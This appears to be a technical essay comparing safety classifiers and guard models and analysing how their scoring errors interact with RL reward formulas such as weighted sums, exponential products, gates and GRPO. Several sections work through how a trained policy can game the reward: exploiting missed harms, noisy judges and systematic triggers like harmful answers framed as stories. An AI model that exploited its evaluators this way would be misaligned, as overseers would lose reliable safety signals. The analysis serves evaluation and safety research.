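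Violent content includes threats, such as the chatbot suggesting that the user tell the neighbour he will end up in hospital if the dog barks again. It also includes praise for violence, such as saying that whoever poisoned the last dog did the street a favour. A scene for a novel that describes every wound in a dog fight counts as graphic description, and calm directions for poisoning the dog count as help with violence. The directions are probably the most dangerous of the four and the least hostile in tone.

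### The main instruments

Perspective returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of several attributes, including toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content. Higher scores are worse. *perspective package*, the documentation of a tool for querying the service, defines an identity attack as targeting someone because of their identity, and a threat as describing an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence. These attributes separate rudeness from hate and from threats. Like DeepEval's standard toxicity metric, they don't cover politely worded instructions for causing harm.

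Many researchers kept only the toxicity score. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective and finds that some used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning the mismatch. In one test it cites, the score's F1 against human labels of incivility in congressional tweets never rose above 0.33 at any threshold. Perspective's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Jigsaw's annotators could mark a comment as toxic if it was either. Rudeness does not always drive people away. In an experiment the paper also cites, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

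OpenAI's free moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a flag and a score for each of 13 categories. It divides violent content more finely than the other instruments do. According to OpenAI's *Moderations*, "harassment/threatening" and "hate/threatening" cover threats, "violence" covers depictions of death or injury, and "violence/graphic" covers detailed depictions. "Illicit/violent" covers advice on violent wrongdoing or on getting a weapon. Praise of violence has no category of its own.

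OpenAI published its information sheet in June 2026, but the model dates from September 2024. The sheet reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The area is 0.875 for violence, 0.790 for hate and 0.637 for threatening harassment. Threats may be harder to recognise than depictions of violence, but part of the gap could arise because this measure tends to be lower for categories with few examples.

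A classifier of this kind infers the rules from thousands of labelled examples rather than from a written policy, so developers have to retrain it when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models that take both a policy and a text and return a verdict with their reasoning. A developer can change what counts as hate by editing the policy. The models are slower, though, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate. OpenAI also tested the models on several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if every verdict was right. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger model was correct in 46.3% of cases and GPT-5 in 43.2%.

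Guard models usually come with a fixed list of hazards, such as the fourteen in Llama Guard 3. Some researchers count every hazard on the list as toxicity. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) measured toxicity as the share of outputs that a guard model marked unsafe for any reason, including privacy violations. They used two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, and concluded that relying on one underestimates toxicity.

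The non-profit MLCommons maintains a similar list for its safety benchmark. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines twelve hazards, and a response either violates the standard or doesn't. A chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one, and characters in a story may say things that the chatbot may not. The chatbot may demean people for their profession, politics or criminal history, but not for sensitive personal characteristics. Medical and legal advice passes if it carries a disclaimer, and MLCommons tells annotators not to check whether the advice is true. A response recommending a dangerously wrong dose of sleeping pills would therefore pass this rule if it also told the user to ask a doctor.

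*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) classed non-sexual child abuse as a non-violent crime and did not list violence against animals among violent crimes. Version 1.0 of the benchmark counts both as violent crimes, so a chatbot that helps someone poison a dog now fails in that category.

Qwen3Guard sorts unsafe responses into eight broad categories. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines "Violent" to include both instructions for violence and depictions of it, so a bomb recipe and a battle scene can get the same label. "Unethical Acts" includes hate speech, insults, threats, bias and defamation, so developers can't use that label to measure how often a chatbot produces hate speech.

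### One response under different schemes

Eleven of SafeCtrl-RL's twelve categories come from Llama Guard 2, an earlier version of Meta's guard model. These eleven match AILuminate's hazards except for defamation, which they omit. Orme and colleagues added the twelfth, rudeness. The table applies the published definitions of five schemes to six invented responses about the neighbour's dog. The classifiers themselves might label the responses differently.

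| Response | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | AILuminate | Qwen3Guard | SafeCtrl-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls dog owners selfish idiots | Toxicity, insult | Harassment | Acceptable | Unethical acts | Rudeness, perhaps hate |
| Politely calls a nationality unfit to keep animals | Identity attack | Hate | Hate | Unethical acts | Hate |
| Suggests threatening to put the neighbour in hospital | Threat | Harassment/threatening | Non-violent crimes | Unethical acts | Violent crimes |
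| Praises whoever poisoned a dog | Perhaps toxicity | Perhaps violence | Violent crimes | Unethical acts | Violent crimes |
| Describes a dog fight in gory detail for a novel | No clear match | Violence/graphic | Acceptable | Violent | Violent crimes |
| Gives polite directions for poisoning the dog | No clear match | Illicit/violent | Violent crimes | Violent | Violent crimes |

The insult's score can depend on a few words in a definition. SafeCtrl-RL's hate category covers demeaning content about "protected or identifiable groups", and people who leave their dogs outside are arguably an identifiable group. An evaluator that follows AILuminate would give the dog answer a safety score near 1, while one that follows SafeCtrl-RL could mark it down in two categories. Wording also matters for the novel scene, because SafeCtrl-RL's violent crimes category includes content "involving" acts of physical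 violence. Read literally, that would also include a news report about a murder.

The choice of critical categories can also decide whether an answer gets any reward. Orme and colleagues suggest a minimum score of 0.8 for these categories but give only examples of them. One example, toxicity, is not among the twelve categories, and the nearest is rudeness. Suppose the dog answer scores 0.6 for rudeness, 0.9 for hate and 1 for violent crimes. If rudeness is critical, the answer gets no reward despite its sound advice; otherwise it keeps its reward.

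The examples also leave out self-harm, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons, which SafeCtrl-RL lists as separate categories. A developer who took the three examples as the full list could build a system that cancels the reward when a response contains an insult but not when it gives instructions for making a bioweapon.

### Probability and severity

A safety score can express how likely a response is to break a rule, how serious the breach is, or what share of people would object. According to Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, a toxicity score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

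In practice, Jigsaw's scores can't be read as the probability that a comment is toxic, because that probability depends on how common toxic comments are on a given forum. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on data in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 80% of the comments scoring 0.8 in such data are toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. The odds for a comment scoring 0.8 then fall to 4 to 19, so only about 17% of such comments are toxic.

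Even an accurate share of objectors would be a poor measure of severity. Ivry and Watanabe had five people rate 100 of their unsafe dialogues, which covered all five severity levels. The raters marked the mildest dialogues as unsafe 90% of the time and those at the second level 96% of the time. They marked every dialogue from the third level up as unsafe, so the share of objections was the same for moderate and extreme cases. The raters could judge severity when asked directly, coming within one level of the intended severity 83.5% of the time for dialogues they recognised as unsafe.

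If a developer treats the probability that a response breaks a rule as a measure of how serious the breach is, the evaluator will be too strict about obvious minor breaches and too lenient about uncertain serious ones. Suppose a guard model gives the insult to dog owners a 95% chance of breaking a rule and the earlier ambiguous paragraph about rat poison a 30% chance. With a threshold of 50%, the system blocks the insult and passes the paragraph. But if an insult does 1 unit of harm and usable poisoning instructions do 50, the expected harm is 0.95 for the insult and 0.3 × 50 = 15 for the paragraph.

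A prompted judge might also make the opposite mistake and give a safety score of 0.7 to a breach that is certain but mild. The gate that Lee and colleagues used would then send the response to a second judge as a doubtful case, although the breach is not in doubt. The judge would also appear badly calibrated, because nearly all the responses with that score would break a rule.

Product documentation often doesn't make the difference clear. AWS's *Score definitions*, which covers the content filters in Amazon Bedrock, uses "severity score" for a number that measures how closely a text matches the definition of a safety check. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes OpenAI's scores as calibrated. OpenAI's information sheet offers no evidence for this, because it reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on how the scores rank the texts.

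Qwen3Guard's three labels also form only a loose severity scale. Its developers call Safe, Controversial and Unsafe "severity levels", but they define Controversial as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to dispute. To find such content, they split their training data in half, trained a strict and a lenient model on each half, and used each pair to label the other half. They marked a text as Controversial when the two models disagreed. The label therefore identifies borderline cases, which could be trivial or very serious.

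How a developer counts that middle label, Controversial, can greatly change the results. When the largest Qwen3Guard model classified users' prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot, its F1 was 0.69 with Controversial counted as unsafe and 0.83 with it counted as safe. On another test set, Aegis, counting it as unsafe gave the higher F1, 0.91 against 0.76. The two sets evidently have different thresholds for what is unsafe. Qwen3Guard's headline average uses the better setting for each test set, but a developer with unlabelled traffic couldn't know in advance which setting would work better.

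AILuminate does not account for severity. Within a category, it counts a response that endorses a punch and one that helps plan a massacre as one violation each. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a risk, which combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences. They did not design their list of hazards to assess the risk of actual harm.

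### The response alone or in its conversation

"Yes, that would be enough" is harmless if the user asked whether a half-hour walk would tire the dog out, but dangerous if they asked whether a certain amount of rat poison would kill it. An evaluator that receives only the response has to give it the same score in both cases. A harmless response can also look bad without its context. If a student asks about the history of a slur, a response that quotes the slur to explain it may appear hateful to an evaluator that doesn't have the question.

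Perspective scores a short text without the conversation around it. Hartmann and colleagues report that this led it to label counterspeech, in which people argue against hate, as hateful. They also cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. The insult in the dog answer comes at the end, so Perspective could have missed it in a longer answer.

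Newer instruments consider more of the conversation. Qwen3Guard receives the dialogue and labels the latest message, and gpt-oss-safeguard can classify a full chat. AILuminate uses one prompt and one response. Its annotators judge the response and use the prompt only to understand it, so a vile request does not by itself make a refusal fail. If the exchange is truly ambiguous, they assume that the user means no harm. This prevents some false alarms, but because the test uses single exchanges, it does not cover a user who spreads a harmful plan over many innocent-looking questions. SafeCtrl-RL also worked on single exchanges, and Orme and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

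### Perspective and its closure

Perspective became a standard research tool because it was free, fast and easy to use, and because it carried Google's name. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In Hartmann and colleagues' review, 83 papers tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 61 used it to evaluate the models. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will end on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will offer no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool.

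Results from different years had stopped being comparable long before the announcement. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, with good reason, since slurs and coded language change. But users couldn't choose a version, and Jigsaw didn't announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings used to test whether a model continues them in a toxic way. In the published scores, from before September 2020, 21,744 of the openings counted as toxic. When they rescored the same openings in February 2023, only 11,676 did. The paper's text gives this as a 49% drop, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat the figure, but the counts give 46%.

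Researchers often compare new scores for their own method with scores for older methods copied from earlier papers. If Perspective has since started giving the same text lower toxicity scores, the new method looks better than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of UDDIA, a technique for reducing toxicity that was then months old. Its expected maximum toxicity, the average of the worst score among 25 responses to each prompt, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a widely used benchmark. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place.

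Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggested that maintainers keep a fixed control set of texts and rescore everything if its scores change. Nobody will be able to follow this advice with Perspective after 31 December, so Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of a new classifier can compare it with those scores, but they can't use the archive to find out how Perspective would have scored a new chatbot's answers.

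Some developers also used Perspective both to filter their training data and to evaluate the finished model, which concealed Perspective's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged a kind of harmless text, the model was trained on less of that text and then scored better for avoiding it.

Hartmann and colleagues draw up ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. Among other things, it should have citable versions, document what it measures and where that stops applying, and accept the conversation as input. Its scores should reflect how far people agree, and it should be independent of the systems it evaluates. They want several institutions to fund it so that it can continue if one withdraws. They also acknowledge that Jigsaw documented Perspective unusually well, so the long list of known faults isn't evidence that it was worse than its closed competitors.

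In their view, no available classifier comes with both fixed versions and a statement of the limits of what it measures. They object that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a single "latest" label and can change the model without changing the label. This is too harsh, because OpenAI's reference also lists the dated version, which developers can request for as long as OpenAI keeps it running. With a guard model that takes a written policy, developers have to keep the same policy wording as well as the same model. SafeCtrl-RL uses Gemini 2.0 Flash as its judge, so it depends on Google to keep that model available, much as the Perspective studies depended on an outside company.

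## How the reward formula magnifies or dampens a scoring error

The formula that combines the quality and safety scores determines how much a scoring error changes the reward. If a judge gives a response a safety score of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the reward falls by 2% under one common formula and by 19% under another. If the formula includes a gate, an even smaller error can reduce the reward to zero.

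### Ways to join the scores

The simplest formula is a weighted sum, r = wq + (1 − w)s, in which high quality can make up for poor safety. Yuan and colleagues instead multiply the two scores, r = q × s, which prevents this. Their safety model gives 0 to a severe or clear-cut violation and an intermediate score to a minor or borderline one.

Orme and colleagues use an exponential weighted product:

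r = q^(αβ) × s^((1 − α)β)

Here α sets the balance between quality and safety, and β sets how sharply the reward falls as either score drops below 1. SafeCtrl-RL uses α = 0.6 and β = 10, so its reward is q^6 × s^4.

The table applies the three formulas to the invented scores for the fireworks answers, with w = 0.6 in the sum. In the second row, the evaluator misses the harm in the full answer and gives it a safety score of 0.9.

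| Response | q | s | Sum | Product | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, harm caught | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer, harm missed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.000001 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Every formula ranks the refusal with alternatives first when the scores are right and the full answer first when the evaluator misses the harm. In the second case, the full answer earns 18% more than the refusal with alternatives under the sum, 35% more under the product, and over seven times as much under the exponential form. The exponential form also gives the bare refusal almost no reward, so a policy gains almost nothing by choosing it over a harmful answer that the evaluator catches.

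Orme and colleagues add a gate that sets the reward to zero if the lowest score in any critical category is below a threshold such as 0.8. For Llama 2 (2023), Meta instead used the safety score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score alone. On an untagged prompt, misreading a safety score of 0.95 as 0.20 therefore didn't change the reward, but for an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9, misreading 0.14 as 0.16 raised the reward from 0.14 to 0.9.

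### What a small misreading costs

The effect of a small error on the exponential form is easiest to derive from its logarithm:

ln r = 6 ln q + 4 ln s

Differentiating both sides gives

dr/r = 6 × dq/q + 4 × ds/s

A 1% error in the safety score therefore changes the reward by about 4%, and a 1% error in the quality score changes it by about 6%. Under the plain product, a 1% error in either score changes the reward by 1%. Under the weighted sum, an error of ds in the safety score changes the reward by (1 − w) × ds, regardless of the quality score.

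For example, suppose a response's true usefulness and safety scores are both 0.95, but the judge scores its safety at 0.90, an error of about 5%.

| Formula | Correct reward | Reward after the misreading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, 0.6q + 0.4s | 0.950 | 0.930 | −2% |
| Product, q × s | 0.903 | 0.855 | −5% |
| Exponential, q^6 × s^4 | 0.599 | 0.482 | −19% |

If the error were in the quality score instead, the exponential reward would fall by 28%. SafeCtrl-RL is therefore more sensitive to errors in scoring relevance and coherence than to errors in scoring harm.

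The exponential form magnifies real differences as well as scoring errors, so these percentages make it look worse than it is. If two responses truly deserve safety scores of 0.95 and 0.90, their rewards also differ by 19%. A developer who uses the formula only to pick the best response would get the same choice with any positive β, because the reward is q^α × s^(1 − α) raised to the power β, and raising positive numbers to the same positive power keeps their order.

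In training, however, β changes how much each difference in score affects the reward. For example, four perfectly safe responses to one prompt might have quality scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. Under the product, the rewards for the two poor responses differ by 0.1 and those for the two good ones by 0.05. Under the exponential form, the gaps are 0.01 and 0.20. A scoring error of 0.05 near the top then changes the reward about 18 times as much as a real difference of 0.1 near the bottom. The exponential form therefore dampens errors about poor responses and magnifies errors about good ones. For a response of perfect quality, an error in s has a larger effect than under the product once s is above 0.63.

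The exponential form also makes the reward hard to interpret, because a small gap in scores can produce a large gap in reward. A response that just reaches SafeCtrl-RL's acceptance level, with 0.9 on both scores, earns a reward of 0.35. Orme and colleagues report an average reward of 0.82 with their system and 0.31 without it. If every response had equal quality and safety scores, those averages would correspond to scores of 0.98 and 0.89, though the real averages probably mix near-perfect responses with very poor ones.

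Orme and colleagues chose α and β by trying 25 combinations on one chatbot. The chosen pair reached a performance score of 0.833, against 0.813 for the same α with β = 1, which is a small gain for a tenfold increase in sensitivity to scoring errors. The comparison may also be unfair. The performance score is the reward itself, so if each combination's score was computed with its own α and β, the 25 results are on different scales.

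### Random noise can raise the reward

Random errors in the safety score cancel out over many responses under the sum and the product, because the reward rises in a straight line with the score. Under the exponential form, s^4 curves upwards, so an error that raises s adds more to the reward than an equal error in the other direction takes away.

Suppose the true safety score is 0.8 and the judge returns 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. The average score is right. But the average of 0.7^4 and 0.9^4 is 0.448, while 0.8^4 is 0.410, so the noise raises the average reward by 9%. In general, if an error e is symmetric around zero with variance σ²,

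average of (s + e)^4 = s^4 + 6s²σ² + average of e^4

Both added terms are positive. The same noise in the quality score has a larger effect, raising the average of q^6 by 24%.

A policy can therefore gain reward by writing answers that the judge scores inconsistently, even if they are no safer than before. The effect can reverse for scores near 1, because 1 is the maximum. If the true score is 0.95 and errors of 0.1 would take it to 0.85 or 1.05, the evaluator has to cut 1.05 to 1. The average of s^4 is then 0.76, compared with 0.81 without errors.

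### What a gate adds

A gate is useful because an average can hide a serious violation. If a response scores 0.4 for hate and 1 in eleven other categories, the average is 0.95, and s^4 is still 0.81. A gate based on the lowest score gives the response a reward of 0.

A gate that cancels the reward when any check fails produces more false alarms than a single check would. If each of twelve checks wrongly fails 1% of harmless responses and their errors are independent, the chance that a harmless response passes them all is 0.99^12, or 0.886, so the gate cancels the reward of about 11% of harmless responses. Reducing this to 1% would require each check to wrongly fail only about one harmless response in 1,200. The total is lower if the checks tend to fail on the same responses, and it would be 1% if they always failed together.

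Twelve checks don't reduce missed harm in the same way. A response that is harmful in only one category gets through whenever the check for that category fails. If the hate check misses 20% of hateful responses, the gate misses 20% of those that are only hateful, however well the other eleven checks work. Extra checks help only with harm that falls into several categories. A threat against a religious minority might count as both hate and violence, and two independent checks that each miss 20% would both miss only 4% of such threats. Adding a category to a gate always risks more false alarms, but it catches more harm only if the new check covers something the others miss.

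Errors near the threshold are a separate problem because the reward jumps there, so the percentages in the earlier table don't apply. A response with q = s = 0.95 and a lowest critical score of 0.81 gets a reward of 0.60. If the judge scores that critical item 0.79 instead, the reward is zero. An error in the other direction would let a response that should have failed keep its full reward.

If the judge's errors are random, the chance of passing rises gradually with the true score, which smooths out this jump. With normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.05, a response with a true critical score of 0.75 passes 16% of the time, one at 0.80 passes 50%, one at 0.85 passes 84%, and one at 0.90 passes 98%. Training on such a gate rewards a policy for staying well above the threshold, which is probably what its developer wants. But a judge may make the same error on every response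 of a given kind. The jump then remains, but at the wrong true score, and the policy can settle just above it.

### Limiting average harm

Safe RLHF treats safety as a limit on the whole policy. As Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), the policy maximises its average helpfulness reward while keeping its average cost, a learned score for harmfulness, at or below zero. Training turns the limit into a penalty, so each response earns

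helpfulness reward − λ × cost

The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, never going below zero. An error of 1 in the cost of a response changes its reward by λ, so the same error can matter a lot at one stage of training and very little at another.

An average limit also allows harmless responses to offset harmful ones. If 10% of responses have a cost of 9 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is zero and the policy meets the limit. If the cost model then misses half of the harmful responses and gives them −1 as well, the average drops to −0.5. λ starts to fall, which weakens the penalty on the harmful responses that the model scored correctly.

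Chittepu and colleagues add a safety margin and a final test. During training, they require the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay under the limit. Afterwards they score the policy's responses to held-out prompts and compute an upper bound on the average cost:

upper bound = average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m)

Here m is the number of responses, and t is a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on the risk the developer accepts. If the bound is above zero, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. For example, with 400 responses, a standard deviation of 4 and an accepted risk of 10%, t is about 1.28. An average cost of −0.3 then gives a bound of −0.04 and passes, while an average of −0.2 gives 0.06 and fails. Random noise in the cost scores increases the standard deviation and makes the test stricter, whereas under the exponential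 form noise can raise the reward.

The method is guaranteed to have at most a 10% chance of returning a policy above the cost limit. This guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and it applies to the learned cost score, which may not match actual harm. If the cost model consistently misses some kind of harm, more test responses will tighten the bound without correcting for the missed harm.

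The position of zero is also uncertain. Like a reward model, a cost model trained only on comparisons has no natural zero. Safe RLHF adds terms to the training loss that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless responses down. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms and use the standard comparison loss, which does not set zero as the border between harmless and harmful.

### Why useful harm earns the most

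If the evaluator gives a harmful response a safety score of 1 instead of 0, a weighted sum raises the reward by 1 − w, however useful the response is. Under a product, the same error raises the reward by the usefulness score q, so a vague answer with q = 0.2 gains 0.2 and a detailed one with q = 0.9 gains 0.9. Under the exponential form, these two answers gain 0.00006 and 0.53.

Yuan and colleagues define direct helpfulness as how fully a response carries out the user's stated task, so when the task is to build a weapon, the most helpful answer is also the most dangerous. If the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, that answer gets zero when the evaluator recognizes it as unsafe, but a higher reward than a vaguer answer when the evaluator misses the danger.

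In the fireworks example, the reward formula determines how often the evaluator must miss the harm before the full answer gets a higher average reward than the refusal with alternatives. Suppose the evaluator gives the full answer a safety score of 1 when it misses the harm and 0 when it catches it. Under the product, the full answer's average reward is 0.9 times the miss rate and the refusal's is always 0.6, so the full answer gets more only if the evaluator misses the harm more than 67% of the time. Under the sum with w = 0.6, the threshold is 55%. Under the exponential form it is only 9%, because the refusal's reward (0.6^6, or 0.047) is about 9% of what the full answer gets when the harm is missed (0.9^6, or 0.53).

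Orme and colleagues chose a sharp formula so that a policy couldn't trade safety for quality, and it works when the scores are right. When the evaluator sometimes misses harm, the high power on quality shrinks the reward for a safe but less complete answer, which makes gambling on a harmful one more attractive. The gate doesn't help if the checks behind it also miss the harm.

The comparison also shows why credit for a useful refusal matters. If the only safe answer the policy can write is a bare refusal with q = 0.1, a miss rate of 11% is enough to give the harmful answer a higher average reward under the product, and two misses in a million are enough under the exponential form. Counting safe alternatives as helpfulness, as Yuan and colleagues do, reduces this problem.

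False alarms also reduce the reward more for high-quality responses. When the reward is the product of quality and safety, cutting a harmless response's safety score from 1 to 0.5 lowers its reward by 0.45 if its quality is 0.9, but by only 0.1 if its quality is 0.2. If the evaluator often raises false alarms on medical questions, the policy loses the most reward on its best medical answers.

### Choosing the best of many responses

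Developers often have a chatbot write several responses and keep the one with the highest score. This favours good responses, but also responses that the evaluator scored too high. If all the responses are equally good and the evaluator's errors are random, the winner is the one whose error raised its score the most. If the errors are also normally distributed, the winner's score is on average 1.0 standard deviation too high with 4 responses, 1.8 with 16, and 2.5 with 100. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner among 100 responses would score about 0.13 too high on average.

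When the responses really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves,

expected true score = average + (V / (V + E)) × (measured score − average)

where V is the variance of the true scores and E is the variance of the errors. If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's apparent lead is error. A more consistent evaluator reduces that share, but scoring more responses doesn't.

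Missed harm can be worse, because one large error is enough for a harmful response to be selected. If 10% of a chatbot's responses to a prompt are harmful and the evaluator misses 10% of those, then 1% of all responses are missed harms. The chance of at least one among 16 independent responses is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. When the reward is the product of the usefulness and safety scores, a missed harm that is also the most useful response is selected, so the share of missed harms among the responses that reach users could rise from 1% to nearly 15%.

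Repeated attempts have a similar effect, because each round of rewriting in SafeCtrl-RL is another chance for the evaluator to make a mistake. If a chatbot wrote a harmful answer every time and the evaluator had a 5% chance of passing each one, there would be a 19% chance of one getting through within four rounds. That chance would be lower if the evaluator gave similar answers the same verdict.

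Selection can also make a whole policy look safer than it is. Chittepu and colleagues evaluate one candidate after another on the same data during training, so they widen their safety margin at that stage and use separate data for the final test.

### Yes-or-no rewards and the factor J

Many rewards have only two values. Lee and colleagues tested a version of their reward that gave 1 when the judge's probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and another that gave 1 minus that probability. Responses with harm probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 receive 1 and 0 under the two-value version, but 0.55 and 0.45 under the other. A harmful response that the judge confidently rates as safe receives at least 0.93 under either version.

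Two error rates describe a yes-or-no reward. Let m be the share of harmful responses that earn 1 (missed harms) and f the share of harmless responses that earn 0 (false alarms). A harmless response then earns 1 − f on average, and a harmful one earns m. If r* is the reward that a perfect evaluator would give, both cases fit one formula:

expected reward = m + (1 − m − f) × r*

The first term is the same for every response, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. What remains is the factor in brackets, which statisticians call Youden's index, J:

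J = 1 − m − f

J is the average difference in reward between a harmless and a harmful response. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that scores at random.

The invented evaluator that missed 40 of 160 harmful responses and flagged 30 of 840 harmless ones has m = 0.25 and f = 0.036, so J is 0.71. If a policy makes an extra 10% of its responses harmless, its average reward rises by only 7.1 percentage points. Raising the evaluator's threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered m to 0.094 and raised f to 0.107, so J rose to 0.80. Precision fell from 80% to 62%, but the evaluator became a better source of reward as measured by J, which, unlike precision, doesn't depend on how common harm is.

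In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), Rad, Filom and colleagues work out how J affects training with GRPO. If p is the share of bad responses to a prompt, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and η is a constant that sets the learning speed, then

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

If J is positive, training makes bad responses rarer. If J is zero, training does not systematically change how common they are, and if J is negative, they come to dominate. The factor p² slows progress once bad responses are rare, because the policy seldom produces one to be trained on.

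GRPO's division by σ hides some of the loss at first. When 16% of responses are harmful, the invented evaluator gives an advantage gap between harmless and harmful responses that is 27% smaller than a perfect evaluator's. When only 1% are harmful, the gap is 65% smaller, because most of the zero scores are now false alarms. According to Rad and colleagues, each doubling of training time eventually cuts the share of bad responses to a quarter with a perfect evaluator, but only to a half if there are any false alarms.

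They conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its end point, as long as J is positive. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues prove that errors lower the end point. The results differ because the second analysis includes a KL penalty. Errors weaken the reward's effect, so the penalty balances it sooner. Most set-ups for training chatbots include such a penalty, so the second result is more relevant to them, and longer training may not make up for a poor evaluator.

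An overall J can also be misleading, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose an evaluator misses 90% of the dangerous answers to questions about some drug and flags 20% of the harmless ones. J is −0.1 for those questions, so training makes the answers more dangerous, even if the evaluator's J over all prompts is 0.7.

### When the errors depend on the response

The formula for the expected reward assumes that m and f are fixed. This means that, whatever the wording, every harmful response is equally likely to pass and every harmless response is equally likely to trigger a false alarm. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random. It calls an error systematic if it depends on the prompt and the response, for example on whether the response contains a certain word.

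An invented example shows how the assumption fails. An evaluator misses every harmful answer told as a story and catches all the others. At the start of training, 10% of the policy's harmful answers are stories, so m is 0.10. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, J is 0.85, which looks excellent. But a harmful story always earns 1, any other harmful answer earns 0, and a harmless answer earns 0.95 on average, so training favours harmful stories over everything else. Once they make up 99% of the harmful answers, m is 0.99 and J is −0.04, even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

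If the evaluator had no false alarms, harmful stories and harmless answers would both receive a reward of 1. Training would then remove the ordinary harmful answers but would not discourage the stories.

The policy can learn this only if it sometimes produces the feature that causes the error, known as the trigger. The outcome also depends on what else comes with the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call the conditional advantage:

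C(t) = average true advantage of the responses that contain trigger t

The true advantage is what a perfect evaluator would give. If C is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than average, and a policy that learns the trigger may keep its good behaviour but stop improving, because everything it writes earns full reward. If C is negative and the trigger is common at the start, training reinforces bad behaviour, and performance could collapse in the arithmetic experiments. A rare trigger with a negative C tended to disappear. J alone does not determine these outcomes, because it is the same whether the trigger comes with good or bad responses, as long as the error rates match.

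Systematic errors don't always grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programs that passed incomplete software tests and finds that training did not increase the share of wrongly accepted programs in any of three model families. However, close to half of the reward for wrongly accepted programs went to real bugs, and these were concentrated in certain tasks, so a developer who looked only at the average would not have found them.

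### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows m and f, a simple correction makes the average reward right again. It reverses the formula for the expected reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − m) / J

The average observed reward is m + J × r*, so subtracting m from each observed reward and dividing by J gives r* on average. For the invented evaluator with m = 0.25 and J = 0.71, an observed 1 becomes about 1.06 and an observed 0 becomes about −0.35. Harmful responses earn 1.06 a quarter of the time and −0.35 otherwise, so they average 0, while harmless responses average 1.

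The correction works only on average. A harmful response that the evaluator misses still receives the higher of the two rewards, which is now 1.05 instead of 1. With a single pair of error rates, the correction shifts and scales every reward by the same amounts, so it can't change the order of any two responses.

In standard GRPO, the correction has no effect when J is positive, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation cancel both steps of the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have, or leave the division out. Without the division, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as lowering the penalty would, and may explain part of the improvement they report in mathematics. If a developer estimates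 separate rates for different kinds of prompts, the correction also changes how much each kind counts.

The developer also has to know the rates. El Mansouri and colleagues give a number of labelled examples that is enough to estimate J to within a chosen relative error d, with a chosen probability of failure u:

examples of each kind = 2 / (d² × J²) × ln(4 / u)

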